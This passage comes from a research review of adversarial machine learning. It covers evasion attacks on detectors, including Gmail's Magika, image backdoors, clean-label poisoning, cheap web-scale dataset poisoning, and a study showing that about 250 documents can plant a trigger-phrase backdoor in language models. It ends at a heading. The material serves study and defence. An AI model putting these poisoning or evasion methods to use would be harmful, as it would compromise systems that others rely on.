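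Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and networks with fewer features generally were too. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models would predict the effect of features, since an attacker with more inputs can add up more small changes. But cutting the features from 123 to 12 made some models easier to fool than models with 30 features. It also lowered the shallowest model's score on ordinary traffic to 0.960, compared with 0.995 with 30 features, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The best simple model beat deeper ones that had undergone adversarial training.

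The two researchers defend their test by arguing that a design able to withstand an attacker with so many advantages is even more valuable in realistic settings. Pierazzi and colleagues' theorem supports this, but only for changes within the tested limits. An attacker who controls the traffic has no obvious reason to keep the total change to the features small.

### The file-type model in Gmail

The best recent test on a working product is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), in which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika, a small neural network used in Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they included Nicholas Carlini. Gmail passes attachments to specialised scanners, such as one for PDFs and another for Windows programs. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but helps decide which scanner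 gets each file. If it mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its length. When the researchers ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes was enough to fool it for 90% of 1,130 test files. In another test, on seven common formats, they changed only bytes that the file format allows anyone to alter, and 13 bytes were enough for 90% of the files. The two tests used different sets of files, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker needs only a few more bytes to keep files valid here.

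They also sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own. This is weaker evidence than the other results because it was a single file that popular virus scanners had already missed, and the researchers had to get it past several other checks, partly with changes that would make some recipients less likely to open it.

Critics of the white-box assumption, including Suciu and colleagues in 2018, often point out that companies keep their models secret. But Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights, so an attacker could compute gradients exactly. Nasr and colleagues presented this as a real case where computing gradients is better than trying simpler tricks. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed for making language models break their rules.

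Nasr and colleagues reported their results by the number of bytes changed but argued that this number means little for malware. A large change to an image might alter what it shows or alert a person, but a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious, and nobody looks at its bytes. They kept the measure because it shows how fragile a model is and lets them compare defences.

Adversarial training was a poor defence for this product, which handles so many emails that even a small drop in accuracy affects a lot of people. Training the network to resist changes of 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist 15 lowered it below 90%. The researchers instead scrambled the input with a secret key before the network read it, using one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models, each with a different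 key, and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time.

Gmail adopted this defence. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key and the weights, or who can change a large number of bytes. The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack. Dalvi and colleagues had a similar aim in 2004, when a filter could succeed by making evasion more effort than it was worth.

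### Backdoors and correctly labelled poison

Poisoning regained prominence through image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg at New York University considered a company that pays someone else to train its network or downloads a trained one. They gave a classifier for American road signs a backdoor triggered by a sticker. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network for a different task, and the sticker reduced the new network's accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

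BadNets appeared at a 2017 NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Its attacker controls the training, including the labels, and is therefore more powerful than most attackers in the early poisoning work. A spammer attacking SpamBayes, for example, could only send emails and wait for users to label them. An attacker with this much control had become more plausible by 2017, because training a large network was expensive and many developers started from networks that other people had published.

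Suciu and colleagues at the University of Maryland wanted a poisoning attack that would work for someone with less control. Their study, presented at USENIX Security in 2018, describes an attacker by four properties, whose initials spell FAIL: the features they know, the algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change. The attacker on PDFrate, for instance, knew 135 of 202 features but could change only 68. An attacker described only as "black-box" could have any combination of these limits.

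One of their examples is a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. Evasion is useless here because the attacker can't alter the app. The attacker has to submit other programs that end up in the detector's training data, and must meet several conditions:

- The engineers decide the labels, so each submitted program has to achieve its effect with the label it deserves.
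- Each one must resemble ordinary training data, or the engineers may remove it.
- The detector must stay accurate on everything else, or the engineers will notice that something is wrong.
- The attack has to work on a detector that the attacker knows only in part.

Suciu and colleagues measure damage to the rest of the detector by dividing its performance after the attack by its performance before, so a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93.1% gives a ratio of 0.98. They built an attack that met these conditions on four applications with three kinds of learning algorithm, and it also got past existing defences. An earlier evasion attack became less effective when they applied the same limits on knowledge and leverage to it. The competitor's app is much like the rival's bid in the SpamBayes study ten years earlier.

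The same year, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, including Suciu and Dumitraș, who had also worked on the FAIL study, published *Poison Frogs!* at NeurIPS. The paper named poisoning with correctly labelled examples "clean-label" poisoning. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a frog, for example, so that a person still labels it a frog but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a chosen picture from another class. A network that learns to call the altered picture a frog tends to call the chosen picture a frog too.

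One poisoned picture was enough for the attack to work when the developer kept most of an existing network and retrained only its last layer. When the developer trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. An attacker has more influence when less of the model is free to adjust, which matches the 2012 results on support vector machines, where Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used a single image to damage a model with a training set of only 100.

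Some poisoning attacks were already limited to correctly labeled examples before the term "clean-label" appeared in 2018. The worm samples that defeated Polygraph in 2006 all carried the correct label, and Nelson and colleagues assumed in 2008 that users would mark the attack emails as spam. The 2018 work added a method for making such examples for deep networks without visible changes.

### Sixty dollars and 250 documents

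By the 2020s, developers were training models on text and pictures from across the internet, which made it much easier for outsiders to contribute training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), presented at the IEEE symposium, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker to poison such data. Several large image datasets are lists of links, so each developer who uses one downloads the pictures again. Some of the domain names in these links had expired and were for sale, and anyone who bought them could choose what later developers downloaded from them.

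The researchers calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two widely used datasets for $60. For the smaller one, which has about 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000 pictures at 0.15 cents each. They also showed that an attacker could poison datasets built from regular copies of sites such as Wikipedia, because a harmful edit only has to last until the copy is made. They warned the datasets' maintainers and suggested inexpensive defences.

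The price of an expired website name is public, unlike the price of changing a word, which Dalvi and colleagues had invented. The $60 is only the price of getting the pictures into the data, not a measure of their effect on a model trained with them. Earlier studies had found that poisoning such a small share could be enough for some attacks, but they used other models and datasets.

In the October 2025 preprint *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions studied how much poison it takes to attack a language model as the model gets larger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in documents that taught the models to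 produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The researchers found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size, and that 100 were not reliably enough for any. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the data instead, a model trained on 20 times as much text would need 20 times as many. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

The earlier theory, which this seems to contradict, concerns an attacker who has to outweigh legitimate data. Kearns and Li's limit is a share of the data, and in Barreno and colleagues' example the number of points an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of legitimate ones. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so more of it gives the model no evidence against what the poisoned documents teach. That probably explains why the required number of poisoned documents stayed so stable, and why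 planting a backdoor is easier than causing a general increase in errors.

Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers did not establish whether 250 documents would also be enough to make a model do something more complicated, or whether the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to get the chosen documents into a developer's training data, although the 2024 study suggests that this may not be very difficult.

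### Dropped, continued or reinvented

The table lists where the main studies of realizable attacks and poisoning after 2014 first appeared.

| Study | Subject | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Šrndić and Laskov, 2014 | PDF malware | IEEE symposium |
| Xu and colleagues, 2016 | PDF malware | NDSS |
| *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, 2017 | PDF malware | CCS |
| Tong and colleagues, 2019 | PDF malware | USENIX Security |
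| Pierazzi and colleagues, 2020 | Android malware | IEEE symposium |
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Backdoors | NIPS workshop |
| Suciu and colleagues, 2018 | Poisoning | USENIX Security |
| Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 | Poisoning | NeurIPS |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Poisoning | IEEE symposium |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | Backdoors | Preprint |

Research on realizable attacks gained standing within the security field. All four leading security conferences published at least one of these studies, whereas most of the early work on poisoning and intrusion detection had appeared at smaller meetings. None of the malware studies in the table appeared at a deep learning conference. These are well-known papers rather than a random sample, so they can't show what share of each conference's programme covered the subject.

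Research on poisoning was more divided between the two fields. Machine learning venues published backdoor and clean-label attacks on image classification, while security conferences published the work on limited attackers and how much poisoning costs. Several people worked in both fields. Suciu and Dumitraș published at USENIX Security and NeurIPS in the same year, and Carlini co-wrote the 2024 study, the 2025 study and the attack on Magika.

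How researchers framed their work is stronger evidence for displacement than where they published it. elShehaby and Matrawy note that most research on adversarial attacks uses image datasets, and their own tests on network traffic use attacks taken from that research. They also begin their history of the subject with images, crediting Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples in 2013.

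## What practitioners made of the research, 2019–2026

By 2019 researchers had published more than a thousand papers on adversarial examples, but few had asked the companies that run machine learning systems what they thought of the threat. Several groups then did, and others studied what attackers were doing to products in use.

### Interviews with companies

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

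All 28 organizations considered the security of their learning systems important, but only five had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Three said they secured these systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. One security analyst, who worried more about malware and targeted phishing, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning software from companies such as Google already resisted these attacks.

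The interviewers also went through a list of attacks and asked which one would do the organisation most harm.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether the training data included a given record | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples made as physical objects | 0 |

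The counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack, so at least one count is wrong. Even so, the attack that researchers studied most ranked near the bottom. The ranking may reflect news coverage more than knowledge of the attacks. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and began posting racist messages after Twitter users manipulated it.

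*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) studied smaller companies in more depth. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals refused to take part. Each participant described a real project, drew the steps from raw data to finished model, and discussed what could go wrong. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says the pandemic forced them online, so they probably took place in 2020.

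Participants often confused attacks on learning systems with other security problems. Someone might start a sentence about evasion and finish it with cryptographic keys. Most did not understand the attacks well enough to protect a working system, and more than a third felt insecure about them. But participants thought about whole workflows, often containing several models, whereas most research papers attack one model on its own. These findings support both the researchers who say that practitioners underestimate the threat and the practitioners who say that researchers study the wrong target.

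Bieringer and colleagues also found evidence of semi-automated fraud against learning systems. So some people were attacking these systems, even if they did not use the methods in the research papers.

Other surveys also found low awareness. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners in 2021 and concluded that companies put functionality ahead of security, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

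### What outsiders can reach

An attack that works in a paper may need access that real companies don't give. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared what six widely studied attacks require, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model theft, with 271 practitioners' answers to an anonymous 43-question survey. The questions included whether outsiders could access a project's training data, send inputs to its model, or see the model's outputs.

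For each of the six attacks, some projects met the requirements, so none was purely academic. But the researchers found that published studies often overstated what attackers could do. Studies of poisoning and backdoors assumed that attackers could change an unrealistically large share of the training data. Studies of evasion and model theft without access to the weights assumed too many queries. In practice, outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or do neither.

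Grosse and colleagues gave the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the training data, which is less than most published poisoning attacks need. The objection that these attacks assume too much access has become weaker for backdoors in language models, since experiments in 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

Practitioners' datasets also often had fewer features than those in research. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that this should make their models harder to attack with many tiny changes. Participants' knowledge of AI security made no difference to the access they reported.

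The researchers recruited unpaid participants through social media, online communities and direct messages, so the sample probably over-represents people interested in the subject. The survey also covers only the access available to the public, and employees and business partners may have more.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In July 2022 Kathrin Grosse opened the Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning security with the results of a survey in which practitioners had responded to the idea of defending their models with "Why do so?". Participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Some participants then tested this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), presented in 2023 at the first IEEE SaTML conference. The six co-authors came from two universities, Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

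Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence in the database of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company whose product looks for phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of well-known companies to steal passwords. The product uses several image classifiers, including ones that recognise logos and find login forms, and gives each page a score. When the score is uncertain, the page goes to a human analyst.

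In July 2022 the product analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most common targets, and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these by eye before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest had confused the detector because they were unlike anything in its training data, for example when a company had a new logo. The table shows what the attackers had done on the 100 pages.

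| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a pattern to the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words around the login form | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

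Some pages combined several changes, so the counts add up to more than 100. Many of the changes stopped software from reading the text in an image, as spammers had done with noisy pictures in the 2000s. None of them required a gradient, and an attacker would have had trouble using one. To find out whether a page had been caught, the attacker would have had to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a list of blocked sites.

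This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. An attacker who followed Biggio and colleagues' 2013 method would push the score as far towards "harmless" as possible, and the page would never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also conceded that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. Their paper ends by admitting that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet!"

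### Four layers at Facebook

Research on spam detection usually assumes that a single classifier examines the content and immediately tells the attacker whether it passed. Apruzzese and colleagues described how Facebook handles someone who wants to post, say, a pornographic picture with a link. The attacker has to get past four layers:

- **Automation:** whether a script or bot is acting, which also catches anyone who sends many test queries in a short time.
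- **Access:** whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
- **Activity:** whether the account behaves like an ordinary user, for instance in how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
- **Application:** whether the content itself breaks the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech.

In Facebook's defenses, the deep networks that researchers usually attack operate mainly in the last layer. A black-box attack like the one in Evans's 2018 talk needs so many queries that the first layer would probably stop it. An attacker who is blocked can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook might ban the account, delete the post, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait. It may also quietly limit how often a suspicious account can act.

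If each of the four layers independently stopped 80% of the attempts that reached it, 0.16% of attempts would get through. An attacker who could always fool the last layer would get five times as many through, but that is still only 0.8%. Apruzzese and colleagues gave no real rates, so they explained why fooling the classifier may not be enough but did not show how much the other layers help. They also warned that a complicated system is not necessarily secure. The phishing detector combined several models too, and blurred logos still confused it.

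### A contest scored by queries

Researchers often measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues questioned this measure using data from a 2021 contest run by security companies. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to edit the code of each so that the page looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages against all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

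| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack took about half as much effort as the third-place attack if effort is measured in queries. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages and phishing instead of an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. The fourth-place team sent 31 times as many queries as the winners, but it probably automated them, which may have taken little human work.

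The dates are also a rough measure of effort, because nobody recorded how many hours the teams worked and the public leaderboard gave the later teams an incentive to wait. After day 12, everyone knew they had to use fewer than 608 queries to win. A real phisher would have had no reason to spend weeks saving 288 queries unless the target was counting them.

### Three papers with a price in dollars

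Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks, 78 of which considered only deep learning. About 63% of the 88 tested on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real learning system.

Just over a quarter of the 88 papers did not mention cost. Only three gave an amount in dollars, and those amounts covered expenses but not people's time. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, while papers on defences measured how much the defence reduced performance. The neglect of cost is more striking at these security conferences, where reviewers asked for a believable attacker, than it would have been at ICLR.

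The 88 papers used inconsistent terms for what attackers know. One used "white-box" for an attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data, while another used "grey-box" for an attacker with the same knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended dropping these labels and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system. They also recommended using "evasion" to mean the attacker's goal of getting past a detector, because an attacker can do so by planting a backdoor as well as by altering an input.

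The paper takes four positions, which apply to researchers and companies alike:

- A threat model must cover every component of the system, not only the learning model.
- It must include the costs of both the attacker and the defender.
- Companies and universities must work together, for example through rewards for finding flaws or published outlines of how real systems work.
- Researchers must share their code, and others must treat the mistakes they find in it as something to learn from.

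Under the second position, the designer estimates what an attack would cost the attacker and what the attacker would gain, and uses this to judge how likely the attack is. The designer then works out the risk from the likelihood and the damage, and decides whether the defence is worth its cost. Dalvi and colleagues had included the attacker's costs and gains in their 2004 spam model. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to count human effort as well, perhaps estimated from the time it took to write the code. They also rejected the assumption, part of Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective, that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

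### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked through this kind of calculation for a company choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary error. They assumed that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles ordinary inputs. The two models then cost the same when

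(1 − p)(1 − A) + k × p = (1 − A + z)(1 − p + k × p)

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's errors, and the right side is the cost of the robust model's errors. If k is 1, the equation simplifies to z = A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, whereas Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight.

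A robust model can still pay off if successful attacks are expensive enough. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses eight points of accuracy, a successful attack has to cost about nine times as much as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues gave the example of a lender that approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may pay the money back or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad, so the loss could be many times larger. But they also noted that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

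They concluded that most companies should not build robust models and should look first at the system around the model. For example, a company can use cryptographic signatures to check that nobody has changed its training data. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data has much influence on the result, protects against attacks that reconstruct private data. They recommended robust models where attacks are realistic and no such remedy is available.

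The calculation depends on p and k, which few companies know, and the surveys suggest that many would not notice an attack. It also compares only two options. Gmail's file-type model lost two percentage points of accuracy under adversarial training, so by the rule for k = 1, the training would have been worthwhile only if at least about 2% of files were attacks. Gmail instead adopted a secret-key defence, which is closer to the ordinary security measures that Raff and colleagues favoured.

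### Attacks that reviewers let through

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues at IBM and Stony Brook University, blamed part of the gap on reviewers. After Athalye and colleagues broke the ICLR defences in 2018, reviewers became suspicious of new defences and expected them to survive an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited queries. Attack papers did not face the same scrutiny. The paper argued that this had held back practical defences, because a defence had to be nearly perfect and built into the model.

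Their main example was an attack presented at USENIX Security in 2023. A hospital uses a model to flag staff who open patient records without a good reason. In the attack, a doctor or nurse first opens other records, chosen so that the model no longer flags the one they want. The attacker knows the model and all or part of the hospital's access logs.

Eykholt and colleagues questioned how medical staff would get hold of a model that the IT department runs. They also compared the information the attack needs with what one doctor sees. A week of logs contained about 82,500 accesses on average, and the attack with partial knowledge used about 24,700 of them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 accesses in a week. This probably understates what a doctor knows, since one patient can account for many accesses and staff also see some of what their colleagues do, but the gap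 is still large. If someone from IT helped, they could bypass the model altogether.

The same attackers would also have to study the model before fooling it, usually by sending it many unusual queries. Eykholt and colleagues measured how visible such queries were and found that simple detection methods could stop existing attacks before they began, though they acknowledged that these methods may not suit every application. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on other data sends few queries or none, and one who has a copy of the target model, which anyone could get in Gmail's case, can prepare the whole attack in private.

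The demand for stronger defences was also reasonable, since most of the ICLR defences had failed. Eykholt and colleagues make a better case for judging attacks more strictly than for judging defences less strictly.

### Missing evidence and early preparation

Companies can report only the attacks they notice, and they have little reason to disclose a successful attack on, for example, a fraud detector. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on learning systems, so a short list of incidents is a poor measure of how many occurred. Grosse and colleagues noted that an earlier survey had recorded both poisoning and evasion in practice.

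The phishing pages are stronger evidence than the short list, because they show what some attackers did when they had a choice. If blurring a logo is enough, a phisher has no reason to train a surrogate model. That could change once designers make their detectors resist the simple tricks.

Security researchers argue that defenders should prepare before attackers do. Biggio made this case on Twitter in July 2022, after Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not its first priority. Biggio largely agreed, and said norm-bounded changes were not much use for malware. But he thought automated searches for changes that work could reveal blind spots in real products and make attacks harder.

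Konstantin Berlin, who led the Sophos team, replied that plenty of other attacks already got past detectors, so he saw no reason to prioritise this one. In his view, building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace took much more effort than finding an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them widely.

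Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both sides made reasonable arguments, but about different attackers. Sophos worried about criminals who send malware to large numbers of people, while many research papers are about attackers who work quietly. A criminal who needs thousands of successes needs a tool that keeps working after Sophos has seen it, whereas a spy may need only one file to get through.

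Preparing for an attack that may never come also costs money, and forecasts of such attacks have been unreliable. In 2020 the market research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The incident reports and the phishing study contain no evidence of a share close to that.

The attack on Gmail's file-type model in 2025 is the best evidence so far for the researchers' side. Nasr and colleagues argued that a flaw in one learning component can weaken a whole production system, even one with several other checks. In response to the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients, they assumed that such an attacker would search in much the same way, but by trying random changes and keeping the best. They found that the gradient was good at picking out the bytes that mattered. The result shows that the method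 works on a deployed product, but they had Google's permission, so it is not evidence that criminals have used it.

Network intrusion detection has no comparable case. In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy still cited Apruzzese as saying there was no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade a detector. They repeated the argument that the most practical attacks are blind changes to the traffic, which are easy to make and require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

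## What researchers say was gained and lost, 2018–2026

Practitioners mostly complained that researchers studied the wrong attackers, while researchers have complained about how little progress they made on the problem they chose. The second complaint is easier to check, because anyone can rerun a norm-bounded attack on a public dataset and compare the results.

### Rules for testing a defence

A year after most of the ICLR 2018 defences failed, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explained how to test a defence properly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The nine co-authors included Carlini and Papernot, who came from security, and Goodfellow and Mądry, who came from deep learning. They credited a line of research that began with Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, and Barreno, whose work the deep learning papers of 2013 and 2014 had not cited.

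"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) gave three reasons to test a model against an attacker. First, a real attacker may want the model to fail. Second, attacks find rare failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Third, attacks show how far machines are from people, who are much harder to fool with small changes. Only the first reason needs a believable attacker, but all three need a threat model, because without one nobody can prove a designer's claim wrong.

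The guide borrows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A designer may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The key that Gmail later adopted for its file-type model only partly meets these conditions, since replacing it would probably mean training a new network.

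The most important part of testing a defence is the adaptive attack, which is built to defeat that particular defence. Standard attacks with their usual settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues also asked designers to release their code and trained models. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as testing their security.

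Some checks can expose a faulty test without any new attack. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and raising the limit on how much the attacker may change a picture should never make an attack less successful. If the limit is very large, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, every picture can become the same plain grey. A network choosing among ten equally common classes can then be right at most 10% of the time.

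The way researchers combine results from several attacks also affects the accuracy they report. Suppose one attack fools a network on pictures 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on pictures 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves the network with 50% accuracy, so a designer who reports the lower result reports 50%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each picture. The network classifies only pictures 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its true accuracy is at most 20%.

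Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow their checklist blindly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. They also noted that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' network, did not satisfy them all.

### A public leaderboard

Readers can't compare defences if each designer tests with a different attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) proposed a common test. It ranked more than 120 published models on a public website by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In an earlier large study, almost every defence had been less accurate under AutoAttack than its original paper reported.

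In late 2020 the RobustBench site listed the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy, close to the 45.8% the group had reported. Some other published defences scored far lower, including one from ICLR 2020 at 0.26% and one from ICCV 2019, a computer vision conference, at 0.28%.

However, designers can build a defence that defeats the particular attacks in a fixed test. The site's maintainers accepted this weakness. They considered adaptive attacks valuable but too slow and varied to standardise, so they restricted the kinds of model they would rank.

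The table shows how scores have risen for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 of 255 steps per pixel value.

| Model's paper | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 65.87% |
| Leader in April 2024 | 73.71% |
| Leader since June 2024 | 75.28% |

The current leader uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after training. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4 steps, MeanSparse raised the best score from 59.56% to 62.12% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. In July 2026, the 75.28% model still ranked first in *VanillaBench*, which covers all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard's four main lists but includes none published after 2024.

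Niklas Bunzel, who compiled *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. A reader who learns that a robust model classifies 84% of unaltered pictures correctly can't tell whether making it robust lowered accuracy by two percentage points or ten. Bunzel looked up ordinary networks of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the loss was 14 points for the ten models that had an exact match.

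A perfect score may also be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the network that scored 73.71%, estimated how accuracy grows with computing power and predicted that some errors would remain even with unlimited computing. One explanation, supported by earlier work, is that an attack on a very robust network can produce a picture that shows no clear object, or an object of a different class. The benchmark counts the network as wrong if it doesn't give the original label, even when a person wouldn't give that label either.

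This weakens one of the main reasons for using a norm bound, the assumption that a small change can't alter what a picture shows. That assumption was safe when tiny changes fooled every network, but becomes less safe as networks improve.

### Nine thousand papers

In 2024 Carlini told a meeting of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, to treat his field as a warning. According to the transcript, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. In 2020 the best CIFAR-10 scores seemed to be rising in a straight line that would reach about 90% by 2024, but they had since levelled off.

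The leaderboard supports a milder version of this. The best score rose by about 22 points between the 2017 paper and late 2020, and by about nine in the next four years, as the share of pictures on which the best network fails fell from 34% to 25%. Researchers were still making progress, but they were far from the trend Carlini had hoped for. Part of the remaining gap may come from altered pictures that no longer match their labels.

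Carlini thought adversarial examples should have been easy to study. Designers train a network by following gradients, and an attacker can search for its mistakes the same way, whereas nobody can search an ordinary program for bugs like that. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, yet designers kept publishing defences that failed.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, built attacks against thirteen more defences. They looked for weaknesses in each paper and its code, then described their attempts in order, including the failures, so that others could learn the method. They thought some of the ideas behind the defences might still make a network more robust.

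In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Carlini, Tramèr and several colleagues tested a new defence that classifies several versions of a picture together. It had seemed promising because its gradients looked meaningful to people, but it turned out to be only slightly robust. They also cautioned that scepticism can go too far, noting that adversarial training succeeded after people had tried similar ideas and wrongly dismissed them.

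Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They were collecting defences to test whether language models could break them automatically. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 1,652 that might describe a defence, and narrowed these to 211 that came with code and differed enough from each other. After a few hours' work on each, they could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

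The thirty failures are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of all defences would fail. Researchers also have little reason to find out, because the field usually doesn't count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, according to Carlini and colleagues. People who publish attacks therefore look for flaws that many defences share, and a defence with an unusual mistake may go unchallenged for years.

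### The Sabre defence

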